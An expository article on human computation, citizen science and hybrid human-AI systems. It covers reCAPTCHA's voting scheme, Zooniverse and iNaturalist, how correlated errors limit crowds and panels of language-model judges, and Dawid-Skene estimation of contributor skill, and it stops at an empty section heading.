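# What citizen science, crowdsourcing and hybrid forecasting show about systems that mix people and AI

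## Human computation and how AI entered it

Human computation is computation in which people do some of the steps because machines do them badly or not at all. A program breaks a large job into small questions, gives them to people and combines their answers. This is how volunteers and paid workers have transcribed old newspapers, sorted galaxies by shape and labelled the photographs used to train programs to recognise objects. For about twenty years, designers have also used algorithms on the same material, and many projects have kept records of who answered what. Developers are now building networks of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and they want people somewhere in those networks to catch mistakes. The records from the older projects offer evidence on where to put these people and how many mistakes they are likely to catch.

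### A worked example: reCAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA is a short test, usually a line of distorted letters, that websites use to keep out automated programs. By 2008 people were typing more than 100 million of them a day. The computer scientist Luis von Ahn and his group at Carnegie Mellon University wanted to put that effort to use. Libraries and companies were scanning old books, but optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns a picture of a page into text, failed on about a fifth of the words in older prints with faded ink. In *reCAPTCHA*, published in *Science*, von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues (2008) described how they sent those words to the people typing CAPTCHAs.

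Two OCR programs read each scanned page. If they disagreed about a word, or if their reading was not in an English dictionary, the system marked the word as suspicious. It then showed a website visitor two distorted words in random order, one suspicious word and one control word whose correct reading it already had. If the visitor typed the control word correctly, they passed the test, and the system kept their answer to the suspicious word as a plausible guess.

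The system accepted a spelling for the unknown word once it had at least 2.5 votes, counting each person's answer as one vote and each OCR program's as half a vote. Two people who agreed with each other and with one of the programs were enough. If the first three people agreed with each other but with neither program, their answer won and the word became a control word for later visitors. If six people asked for a different pair before any spelling had won, the system discarded the word as unreadable. Two human answers were enough for 67.87% of the words, and only 4.06% needed six or more.

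To measure accuracy, the team had two professionals transcribe 50 *New York Times* articles from five years between 1860 and 1970, a total of 24,080 words. reCAPTCHA got 99.1% of the words right, with 216 errors, after a final step that corrected mistakes people predictably make. A standard OCR program alone got 83.5% right, with 3,976 errors. Professional transcription services at the time promised "over 99%" accuracy, which they reached by having two people type every word.

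The 216 errors had many causes. The most common was that the OCR software had divided the page into words incorrectly, and sometimes both programs skipped a word, so no visitor saw it. The system also accepted a word without asking anyone when both programs gave the same dictionary word. About 0.26% of those words were wrong, and adding more voters could not have reduced that rate.

### The terms and where they overlap

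The modern sense of human computation goes back to von Ahn's 2005 doctoral thesis. Quinn and Bederson (2011), in *Human Computation*, a survey of the field, compared his definition with later ones and found two shared conditions. The problem must be one that a computer might someday solve, and the system must direct what the people do. Quinn and Bederson exclude Wikipedia under the second condition because its editors choose which articles to write. Law and von Ahn (2011), in their book *Human Computation*, treat control as a matter of degree, since Wikipedia's editors must also follow rules. The looser view is more useful for a study of checking because people and software review the same Wikipedia edits, regardless of who chose the topic.

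Crowdsourcing means getting work from a large open group, paid or unpaid, usually in small tasks. The journalist Jeff Howe coined the word in *Wired* magazine in 2006 for jobs that an organisation takes from its employees and offers to the public in an open call. Quinn and Bederson distinguish it from human computation, which replaces computers with people, whereas crowdsourcing replaces regular workers with members of the public. Translation by members of the public can be both, because software and professional translators already do this work. A firm that hires a fixed staff to label images is doing human computation without crowdsourcing.

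Citizen science is research in which volunteers from the public collect or analyse data. The US Crowdsourcing and Citizen Science Act of 2016 defines it more broadly, including volunteers who formulate research questions or interpret results, according to *Grand Challenges for the Convergence of Computational and Citizen Science Research* (Fortson, Shanley and colleagues, 2026). Sorting telescope images online is citizen science, crowdsourcing and human computation. Carrying an air-quality sensor around town is also citizen science, but it is not human computation by Law and von Ahn's definition, because the volunteer does no computation.

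All three can be hybrid systems, in which people and algorithms both supply answers to the same body of work. In hybrid forecasting, the answers are probabilities of future events, such as a government falling by June, and a rule combines the human and machine estimates. It is a borderline case of human computation, since Quinn and Bederson exclude prediction markets, where people trade on what will happen. But forecasting also uses one rule to combine many answers, and it has an advantage over galaxy sorting because the right answer eventually becomes known.

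In *Revisiting Citizen Science Through the Lens of Hybrid Intelligence*, Rafner, Gajdacz and colleagues (2021) reserve the term "hybrid intelligence" for systems where people and AI pursue a common goal, do better together than either does alone, and both improve by learning from each other. They add that few projects meet all three conditions. reCAPTCHA in its 2008 form would not meet the third, because its OCR programs were not designed to learn from visitors' answers.

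### The parts of a hybrid system

A contributor is any person or machine that supplies answers in such a system. The system also needs a few other parts, and reCAPTCHA has all of them.

| Part | In reCAPTCHA | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Human contributors | Website visitors | How reliable is each person, and on which items? |
| Machine contributors | Two OCR programs | Do the machines go wrong on the same items as the people, or as each other? |
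| Aggregation: the rule that turns many answers to one question into a single answer | Weighted votes, with 2.5 needed to win | How much should each answer count, and when have enough come in? |
| Routing rule: the rule that decides whether a person or a machine handles an item | People see only the suspicious words | What errors remain among the items that no person sees? |
| Rewards | Entry to the website | Can someone earn the reward without doing the work? |
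| Checkers | The control word, and other visitors who read the same unknown word | Who catches a mistake, and how often? |

The parts depend on one another. reCAPTCHA let visitors in based only on the control word, so anyone who could tell the two words apart could have typed nonsense for the unknown one and still got in. Partly to prevent this, the designers put the words in random order and used only control words that both OCR programs had failed to read, which made them look like the unknown words.

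### Counting mistakes

Ground truth is the correct answer against which contributors are scored. In the reCAPTCHA test it was the professionals' transcript, which itself contained 189 errors. The team found them by checking by hand every word on which reCAPTCHA and the transcript differed, so it would have missed any mistake that both had made. Many projects have no ground truth. Nobody can look up the true shape of a distant galaxy, for example, and Rafner and colleagues note that such labelling tasks use the participants' consensus instead.

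A gold-standard item is a task with a known answer, mixed in with other tasks to test contributors. reCAPTCHA's control word is an example. Employers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, also used gold-standard items to find workers who were submitting junk or had misunderstood the instructions.

When the computer scientist Jim Gray disappeared on a sailing trip in early 2007, more than 12,000 volunteers searched over 560,000 satellite images for a sign of him, without success. A volunteer could err by overlooking his boat in an image (a miss) or by reporting a wave crest as a boat (a false alarm). Telling volunteers to report anything doubtful reduces misses but increases false alarms, which somebody then has to check.

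How much either error matters depends on prevalence, the share of items that have the property being sought. In the Snapshot Serengeti project, volunteers identify animals in pictures from a nature reserve. Serjeant (2024) reports that the project found over 100,000 wildebeest and 17 zorillas, which are small African relatives of the weasel. A program that labelled all of these animals as wildebeest would be right about 99.98% of the time but would miss every zorilla.

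### From human computers to AI agents

"Computer" was originally a job title for people who did calculations. Law and von Ahn trace organised computation back to three astronomers who worked out the path of Halley's Comet in 1758. They also describe a 1938 project that employed more than 450 people without mathematical training to compute tables. The planners gave each person a sheet of explicit instructions. To reduce errors, they sometimes had two people do the same calculation separately and a third compare the results, a recognisable forerunner of reCAPTCHA's voting.

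After machines took over the arithmetic, the modern field developed around tasks they still could not do. Von Ahn's early work turned such tasks into games, most famously the ESP Game, whose players labelled images for fun. Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005, the year of his thesis. According to IEEE Spectrum, it began as an internal system for spreading low-skill but hard-to-automate work across many people, and Jeff Bezos decided to sell it to other companies. By about 2010, about 90% of its tasks paid ten cents or less. Galaxy Zoo, launched in 2007, asked unpaid volunteers to classify galaxies and grew into Zooniverse, which hosts projects in many fields. Galaxy Zoo volunteers sometimes found things that were new to science, including a class of small, bright green galaxies, nicknamed "Green Peas", that a group of them discovered in 2009.

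With machine learning, a person's answer could both settle an item and train a program to handle the next one. For a large image-recognition contest in 2010, Mechanical Turk workers verified the labels on 1.2 million training images, and the winning program scored 71.8% on a test with 1,000 categories. Citizen science projects also began to train programs on volunteers' answers, and Galaxy Zoo later built a model into its pipeline. Serjeant writes that algorithms could now repeat the wildebeest count, but that the zorilla is too rare to supply enough training examples. This argument holds only as long as models need many examples.

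Zooniverse's *AI Ethics Framework* lists the ways its projects now combine volunteers and AI. In some, a model removes blank images or does a first sort before volunteers begin. In others, volunteers' answers train a model meant to take over the task. Volunteers also correct a model's output or review the items it classified with low confidence. These jobs differ considerably as forms of oversight, because volunteers who correct output can catch mistakes the model made with high confidence, while those who receive only low-confidence items don't see them.

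Software built on language models has begun to manage the work as well. *CrowdAgent* (2025) describes a system where AI agents run a labelling job using large and small language models and human experts, and send the hardest items to a person for final review. In its experiments, the system produced more accurate labels than other methods with the same share of human work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes new marketplaces where clients hire agents. These marketplaces copy the bids, profiles and reputation scores of human gig platforms, and clients struggle to identify a reliable agent before it has a track record. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines a marketplace where agents hire people.

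Mechanical Turk has fared worse, and in August 2026 news broke that Amazon would close it on 30 September. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, the service depended on jobs that were easy for people but hard for machines, and it is shutting down because that gap closed.

Volunteer projects, by contrast, are larger than ever. According to the University of Minnesota, Zooniverse received its billionth classification on 29 June 2026. Zooniverse's *One BILLION Classifications!* (2026) reports that more than 3 million volunteers in 160 countries have contributed around 2,000 years of effort across over 550 projects, which works out at about a minute per classification. NASA counts 96 scientific publications from its projects on the platform, 56 of them with volunteer co-authors. Burgess and Blickhan (2026) report in *A New AI Ethics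 Framework for Zooniverse* that nearly a third of Zooniverse projects now use machine learning. In their ethics survey of volunteers, which drew over 1,400 responses, the main worry about AI was that it would harm data quality.

### How far the comparison with AI networks goes

An oversight node is a point in an automated system where a person must check, correct or approve work before it continues. Companies that run AI agents rarely publish what happens at these points. Human computation projects, however, have logged individual answers, often from many contributors on the same item. For some items, the correct answer is known from a control word, a professional transcript or the outcome of a forecast event. Researchers can use these records to work out who was right, which contributors made errors on the same items, and how much an extra checker helped.

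Rafner and colleagues give another reason to study citizen science. Professional researchers rely on tacit experience for much of their problem-solving, whereas a citizen science project has to explain its task clearly enough for a stranger to do it. They are arguing for their own field, but the point is sound, because people and machines can both attempt an explicit task and an outsider can score the results. Fortson and colleagues claim that people catch anomalies, biases and errors of context that AI alone misses. That claim calls for more caution, because it came out of a workshop of specialists and how often people catch such things has to be measured.

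The comparison is weakest on task size. A Zooniverse volunteer spends about a minute on an item and can usually see all of it at once, whereas an agent may produce a long report or a large body of code that could take longer to read properly than its reviewer has. reCAPTCHA also relied on people being better than the machines at the task, but a reviewer of AI agents may be approving work they could not have done themselves.

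Most of these contributors are volunteers who can stop when they get bored, unlike an employee assigned to approve an agent's output. Paid crowd work is closer to the employee's situation, and workers did not always choose it freely. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes turning to the platform full-time after an illness and having "no meaningful choice" about the low pay.

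Mistakes can also do more harm in a network of agents. A misread word in a newspaper from 1860 harms nobody and doesn't affect the next word, but one agent's output is often the next one's input, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it, much as a badly cut page did in reCAPTCHA.

These differences weaken the evidence from good results more than the evidence from failures. If people overlook errors in one-minute tasks that they chose to do, a reviewer with a long document and a deadline will probably overlook more, although higher stakes may make some reviewers more careful. Good results may have depended on the task being short and the person being better at it than the machine.

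## Combining many answers, and why shared errors survive

reCAPTCHA accepted a spelling once two people and one program had read a word the same way. This rule assumes that readers who make mistakes tend to make different ones. If they do, a group can be much more accurate than its members. If they tend to make the same mistakes, extra readers add little, although their agreement looks just as convincing.

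### Majority votes and averages

Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70% of the time, and one person's mistake has no bearing on whether the others are wrong. The majority is right when at least three of the five are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309 (there are ten ways to pick the three)
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

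If five people vote independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With nine such voters, it is right 90% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows, provided that the voters err independently and each does better than chance. On a trick question, voting can make the group less accurate than its members. If each of the five is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

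Five people who always give the same answer are right 70% of the time, exactly like one of them alone. Most real groups fall somewhere in between, and the effect is easiest to calculate for numerical answers. Let each answer have an error that averages zero across questions, with variance s² (the average squared error). Let r be the correlation between any two contributors' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The sum of n errors contains n variances of s² and n(n−1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

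s²[r + (1−r)/n]

The second term shrinks as the crowd grows, but the first stays the same however many people join. Dividing s² by this variance gives the effective number of independent answers, which is the number of unrelated contributors whose average would be equally precise:

n/(1 + (n−1)r)

For 100 contributors, this comes to about 9 when r = 0.1 and about 2 when r = 0.5. The number can never exceed 1/r, so with r = 0.1, expanding the crowd from 100 people to 1,000 only raises it from 9.2 to 9.9. The formula also leaves out any bias that everyone shares. If all 100 people underestimate by ten, their average is also ten too low.

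### When a weaker source helps

It can be worth adding a contributor who is worse than the best one already available. Suppose two sources have unbiased errors, with a typical size (standard deviation) of a for the better source and b for the weaker one. Their errors have correlation r. If the weaker source gets weight w and the better one 1−w, the variance of the combined answer is:

(1−w)²a² + 2w(1−w)rab + w²b²

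With w = 0 this is a², the squared error of the better source alone. The slope there is 2a(rb − a), which is negative when the correlation r is less than a/b, the ratio of the smaller error size to the larger. Giving the weaker source a little weight therefore reduces the error whenever r is below that ratio.

If the weaker source's errors are twice as large, the threshold is a correlation of 0.5. With no correlation, the best choice is to give the weaker source a fifth of the weight, which cuts the variance by 20%. At a correlation of 0.3, the largest possible cut is about 4%. Above the threshold, the best weight is negative, so the rule subtracts part of the weaker answer because it helps estimate the better source's error.

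This depends on choosing the weights well. A plain average of these two sources would have 25% more variance than the better one alone, even if their errors were unrelated. Designers therefore need some estimate of each contributor's skill before they can use the weak ones.

### How alike language models err

Developers often put the same question to several language models and take the majority answer, or use a panel of models to judge another model's work. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models fail in the same way. On one multiple-choice leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even across companies.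 Picking the best model from each company, which is the obvious way to build a panel, therefore tends to select models that fail together.

Some wrong options are tempting, and people choose them too. Shared errors affect a vote the same way whatever their cause. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the majority vote often missed it.

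In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. By the effective-number formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965, the nine models were therefore equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their combined answers were right on 72.0% of the items, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where the same models erred independently, the combined figure was about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

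Ambiguity explains only a little of this result. Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a separate task with definite right answers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More elaborate vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap to independence, apart from one unstable method that did better on one task and worse than a simple vote on another. Kohli also estimated that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks, so people's errors overlap too, but less than the models' errors do.

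Adding more models barely helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three sets of sentence tasks and again found about two effective votes. They also searched for better panels of five or seven models. In all eight tests, they could raise the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points by replacing one or two of its most accurate members with models ranked 15th or lower. This is an example of the weaker-source condition. But the search selected and scored panels on the same items, so it shows that such panels exist but not whether anyone could have picked them in advance.

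Models' confidence doesn't reliably reveal shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested an OpenAI model and three Claude models on 46 hard science questions, and all four were wrong on six of them. When the OpenAI and Claude models shared a wrong answer, both tended to repeat it across runs. The sample is too small to rule out chance, but the result fits the larger studies.

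### Learning which models to listen to

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested whether programs could learn better weights from past answers. Fifteen models estimated probabilities for 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Because a model's training data may include a question's outcome, the main test used only the 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025, later than any of the models' training data. The programs learned their weights from the 160 earlier questions.

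Forecasts were graded by Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. A simple average of the 15 models scored 0.313. Logistic regression, which gives each model a fixed weight, scored 0.241, and a small neural network scored 0.264. Both beat every individual model. But answering 50% to every question, which requires no knowledge, would score 0.25. The simple average did worse than that, and logistic regression did only slightly better.

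The size of a model's weight had a correlation of 0.48 with how independent its errors were and almost none with its accuracy, though with 15 models this is suggestive at most. Nine of the fifteen weights were negative, as the two-source formula allows. Some of the improvement may come from toning down overconfident forecasts, which requires no diversity. Douven found that a formula using only the difference between two models' forecasts scored 0.243, nearly as well as the regression. That formula can only produce probabilities between about 27% and 73%, so its score stays fairly close to 0.25 whatever the models forecast.

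### Mixing people and models

Even fairly inaccurate people could improve a group of models if their errors differ from the models' errors. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, tested this with news headlines. Half were genuine, and in the other half the researchers had swapped the social group, so that a headline about men feeling better off than women became one about women feeling better off than men. People and 18 language models rated how likely each headline was to be real. The average person was right 55% of the time and the average model 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

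They measured overlap with the Q-statistic, which is 0 when two contributors' errors are independent and 1 at maximum overlap. It averaged 0.855 between models, 0.387 between people and 0.548 in mixed groups. Q is on a different scale from r, so it cannot be used in the effective-number formula. They then formed groups of eight and combined each group's answers in three ways.

| Group of eight | Simple average | Fixed weight for each member | Weights that can vary by topic |
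|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| Models picked at random | 65.2% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| People and random models | 64.1% | 70.4% | 77.7% |
| Models with the best benchmark scores | 65.4% | 73.8% | 75.2% |
| People and the best models | 67.8% | 77.2% | 81.3% |

Adding people to randomly chosen models made the group slightly worse with a simple average, but 7.6 points better with weights that could vary by topic. With those weights, groups of people alone also overtook the random models, because the weights could favor the people who were good at each kind of headline. Fewer than half of the models showed a significant bias on the altered gender headlines, but the average of their answers did, because averaging removed the noise and left the bias they shared.

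These results come from one set of headlines and from models that are now outdated. Learning the weights also required headlines whose true status was known, which a system handling new material may not have. As models become more accurate, the ratio a/b falls, so people's errors have to be less and less like the models' for their answers to add anything. People who have already seen the model's answer are unlikely to meet that condition.

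### When people see the machine's answer first

Suppose a program suggests the wrong species for 20% of photographs, and the photographer accepts every suggestion. If a second person judges the photographs independently and makes the same mistake in one in five of those cases, 4% of all the photographs end up with two matching wrong names. If the second person instead half the time accepts the existing name without looking, the figure rises to 12%, although the record shows two votes in both cases.

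This tendency to accept a machine's answer against one's own evidence is called automation bias. A reviewer who reads an AI agent's conclusion before examining the case is in the same position as the second person. Even a careful reviewer may look first for reasons the conclusion is right.

Models influence one another too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) put language models on panels as judges and instructed each to start from a true or a false belief about a topic. The panels read a debate and then discussed it. In panels of seven copies of one model, minority judges with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while minority judges with the wrong answer switched to the right one 8.6% of the time. In panels of seven different models, the first rate fell to 11.1% and the second rose to 27.8%. Discussion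 raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in the diverse panels of seven but did not raise it in the uniform ones. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three, but the design made a gain unlikely because half of the panels had a majority primed with the false belief.

Combining separate votes worked better for human judges. Individuals who read a debate were right 57.6% of the time, while majority votes were right 62.5% of the time. Letting people discuss it afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

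### iNaturalist's species suggestions

iNaturalist is a platform where people post photographs or recordings of wild organisms and others help to identify them. A computer vision program suggests names, drawing on the picture and the location, and users can select one with a click. Under the rule in iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment*, an observation becomes "research grade" when more than two-thirds of identifiers agree on a species or something more precise. It also needs a date, a location and a photo or sound, and the organism must be wild. Two people who agree are enough. One of them may have clicked on the program's suggestion and the other may have confirmed it.

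iNaturalist has tested the results by asking experienced users to check samples. In its largest experiment, with 10,000 observations and more than 2,750 checkers, research-grade records were 95% correct. An earlier iNaturalist experiment put them at 97%, against 79% for observations that still needed identification. The difference cannot all be credited to the extra votes, since easy organisms reach research grade sooner. The checkers also came from the same community, so the tests could miss mistakes that the community shares.

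Errors are more common in groups with many similar species. Bürger and Chory (2024), in *Identification challenges of Castilleja (Orobanchaceae) on iNaturalist*, examined 105,218 research-grade observations of Indian paintbrushes, a group of about 200 plant species. When the first identifier used a suggestion, the first name matched the final one 53.3% of the time, versus 48.5% otherwise. Observations that started with a suggestion also reached research grade sooner, after a median of 3.5 days instead of 7.75.

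Both findings seem to favour the suggestions, but the results would look the same if later users were simply agreeing with the suggestions. Bürger and Chory did not recheck the final names, and they note that users sometimes confirm a wrong first identification. *iNaturalist as a tool in the study of tropical molluscs* describes this in Brazil, where the program tended to suggest European or North American species and users confirmed them. It is unclear how often this happens across the platform. *Quantifying error in occurrence data* (2023) cites evidence that suggestions affect later identifiers less than critics assume.

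### How accepted names return as training data

The program learns from the names the community has settled on. iNaturalist (2026) says it adds a species or other group once there are about 100 photos and 60 observations of it, and updates the model every month or two. The January 2026 version covered 112,613 such groups. In the forum thread *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, the team explained that it tested the program against the community's names, mostly research-grade ones, rather than an expert standard. If people had accepted one of the program's mistakes, the test would count repeating it as correct.

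One user described this loop in the thread *Problems with Computer Vision and new/inexperienced users*, arguing that when several people pick the same suggestion, the algorithm gets several votes, and their choices then reinforce it. Rare species are most at risk. The program cannot suggest a species it has not learned, so it offers a more common relative. If users accept that name, the rare species may never get the 60 observations the program needs to learn it. Bürger and Chory report that the program often suggests two more common species for *Castilleja puberula*, a rare Colorado paintbrush, and that many observations of it never reach research grade.

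The platform has several defences:

- An icon marks names that came from a suggestion, as users explain in *Signifying User IDs versus Computer IDs*. It cannot separate a beginner who trusted the program from an expert who clicked to save typing.
- The rule for combining identifications slightly favours dissent because, according to iNaturalist's *What are the Community Taxon and the Observation Taxon?*, dissenters are often right.
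- Range maps can flag species reported far from where they live. A post in an early discussion, *AI bad fail*, recommended them while acknowledging that people follow suggestions blindly.
- Retraining removes some groups from the model after the community corrects misidentifications.

Location data can also cause errors. *Investigating key drivers influencing AI-based detection and identification of plants* (2026) reports that giving a plant-identification program a more precise location increased its errors on plants not established in the area and did not improve its results on established ones. Plants that are not established include newly arrived invasive species.

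The case for the suggestions is still fairly strong. They give beginners a starting point and seem to shorten the wait for a confirmed name. Research-grade records are mostly correct, and Bürger and Chory cite a comparison of flowering plants from the southeastern United States in which museum specimens had slightly more wrong names than iNaturalist records. The suggestions probably help on balance for common, distinctive species, but two matching names are much weaker evidence than they appear when a rare species has common lookalikes. None of these studies compared how people identified the same photographs with and without the suggestion. Hiding the suggestion and any earlier identifications from a random share of identifiers would show how many second votes are independent.

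## Estimating how reliable each contributor is

Two matching answers are more reliable when they come from people who are usually right, so many projects keep a score for each contributor. A single percentage of correct answers is a poor score because contributors can do well by always giving the most common answer. In Space Warps, a Zooniverse project, volunteers look for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies massive enough to bend the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs or multiple images. Only about one image in 5,000 contained a lens in the project's first search, so always answering "no lens" would have earned a near-perfect score, much as always answering "wildebeest" would have in Snapshot Serengeti.

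A confusion matrix, a table of how often a contributor gives each answer for each true state of the item, avoids this problem. For a yes-or-no question, the table reduces to the hit rate (the share of real lenses that the person calls lenses) and the false-alarm rate (the share of non-lenses that they call lenses). The volunteer who always says "no" scores 0% on both. Someone who ignores the picture and says "yes" 40% of the time scores 40% on both. Neither person's answers carry any information, because answers are informative only if the two rates differ. Even a volunteer who is always wrong is useful, because software can reverse their answers.

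To fill in the table, a project has to know or infer the true state of at least some items. It can test contributors on items whose answers it already knows, or it can infer the true answers and the contributors' skill together from which contributors agree on which items.

### Testing people on known answers

Space Warps relies on gold-standard items. *Space Warps* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) describes the first search, in which about 37,000 volunteers made 11 million classifications in eight months. At first, two in five of the images a volunteer saw were tests. Half of the tests contained a simulated lens, which the team made by adding arcs or extra images to a real survey picture. The other half were real pictures that experts had checked and found to contain no lens. The team reduced the share of tests in steps to one in ten and kept it there so that volunteers stayed alert.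 After each test, volunteers saw a message saying whether they had been right, so the tests trained them as well as measuring their accuracy.

Measuring a contributor's accuracy precisely takes many test items. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, calculate that if an annotator gets 80 out of 100 test items right, the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 74% to 86%. The average Space Warps volunteer saw only 29 test images in the first stage, divided between lenses and non-lenses. The software therefore treated every newcomer as if they were guessing at random, then gradually adjusted its estimates of their accuracy as results came in.

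The test items also have to resemble the real ones. The Space Warps team left out simulated lenses that would be hard to spot, and warned that volunteers would probably find a smaller share of the real lenses than of the simulated ones. *Survey of Gravitationally-lensed Objects in HSC Imaging (SuGOHI)* (2020) describes a search that began in 2018. Volunteers recognised 90% of the easy simulated lenses, but the search put only a third of the hard ones among its promising candidates. A single hit rate per volunteer hides this difference between easy and hard items. *A transient search using combined human and machine classifications* (2017) plotted the skill of 3,158 volunteers separately for objects of different brightness, which the basic Space Warps method does not do.

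Sometimes the known answers are wrong. Stall Catchers is an online game for Alzheimer's research in which volunteers watch short clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and mark each vessel as flowing or stalled. When the organisers compared the crowd's answers with experts' older labels, they agreed less than expected. According to *CrowdBots*, OECD OPSI's 2022 account of the project, the experts then conceded that the crowd had been right in almost every disputed case. Like the check on reCAPTCHA's transcripts, this one could not reveal mistakes that both sides made, because it covered only disagreements.

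### Inferring skill from agreement

Many projects have no known answers at all. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene worked on this problem for medical records, where several doctors may record different facts about the same patient and nobody can tell which is true. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between estimating the truth and rating the observers. For a yes-or-no question it works like this:

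1. Start from the votes. If three out of four contributors say "yes" to an item, give "yes" a probability of 75%.
2. Rate the contributors as if these probabilities were correct. A "yes" on that item adds 0.75 to a contributor's count of hits and 0.25 to their count of false alarms. The average probability across all items gives the prevalence.
3. Recalculate each item. For each possible true state, multiply its prevalence by the probability that each contributor would have given the answer they gave. Then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
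4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 can overrule a majority, as an example from Passonneau and Carpenter shows. Category 1 makes up 20% of items and category 2 makes up 80%. Two annotators choose category 1 for an item and a third chooses category 2. The first annotator says "1" for 75% of category 1 items but also for 40% of category 2 items. The second does so for 65% and 30%. The third is better, and says "2" for only 10% of category 1 items and for 80% of category 2 items. The products are:

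- category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- category 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

Category 2 therefore has a probability of 89%, although it lost the vote two to one.

Agreement alone can reveal who is skilled, as a simplified case shows. Suppose three people, Ana, Ben and Cal, answer yes-or-no questions, err independently, and are each equally accurate whether the correct answer is yes or no. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are p and q, they agree at a rate of pq + (1−p)(1−q). Rescaling accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and perfection as 1 gives a = 2p − 1 and b = 2q − 1. The agreement rate, rescaled in the same way, equals a × b.

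Three people form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. If Ana and Ben agree 74% of the time, Ana and Cal 66%, and Ben and Cal 62%, the rescaled rates are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Ana's score then satisfies:

a² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

Her score is 0.8, so she is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 70% for Cal, without anyone looking up an answer. Dawid and Skene's algorithm uses the full pattern of answers and allows separate hit and false-alarm rates. It is often more accurate than majority voting. Tutorial slides from EACL, a computational linguistics conference, report about 93% accuracy on one set of sentence pairs, three percentage points higher than majority voting.

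### When agreement misleads

The equation a² = 0.64 has a second solution, −0.8. If Ana were right 10% of the time, Ben 20% and Cal 30%, they would agree with one another exactly as often as if they were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, so their answers alone can't distinguish the two cases. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, describe the same ambiguity in the full model, which has one solution where contributors are cooperative and another where they are adversarial and the prevalence is reversed. They rule out the second by requiring every contributor to do better than guessing. Starting the estimation from the majority vote, as is usual, also favours the first solution. Both remedies fail if most contributors have misunderstood the question or are lying. This seems to be rare in ordinary annotation, and Passonneau and Carpenter found no sign of deliberate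 wrong answers in their data.

Shared errors are a more common danger. Suppose Ben is right 70% of the time and Cal copies all his answers, while Ana still works alone and is right 90% of the time. Ana agrees with each of them 66% of the time, and they always agree with each other. The formula now rates Ben and Cal at 100% and Ana at 66%. A plain vote would count Ben's answers twice, but the skill estimate also ranks the best contributor as the worst. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) calls the method "a popularity contest for labels".

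Panels of language models are vulnerable to this problem. Kohli tested a panel of nine models, and Dawid and Skene's algorithm was one of the methods that did little to help. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The best voting method depended on whether most of the judges shared an error or only a small group did. They recommend using trusted examples to choose a method before applying it to new data, so a project that infers contributors' skill from how often they agree still needs some known answers.

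Contributors can make the same errors without copying each other, because some items are harder than others. Passonneau and Carpenter recall a project in which annotators marked names in text and tended to miss the same difficult ones. Dawid and Skene's model assumes that a contributor is equally likely to err on every item of a given type, so it treats such agreement as independent confirmation. Han and colleagues tested this assumption on dental X-rays that five dentists had checked for early decay, and on sentence pairs that Mechanical Turk workers had labelled. They used each fitted model to generate artificial answers and compared these with the real ones. Dawid and Skene's model failed this test. The models that passed included a difficulty for each item and two error rates for each rater.

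### SWAP: updating after every answer

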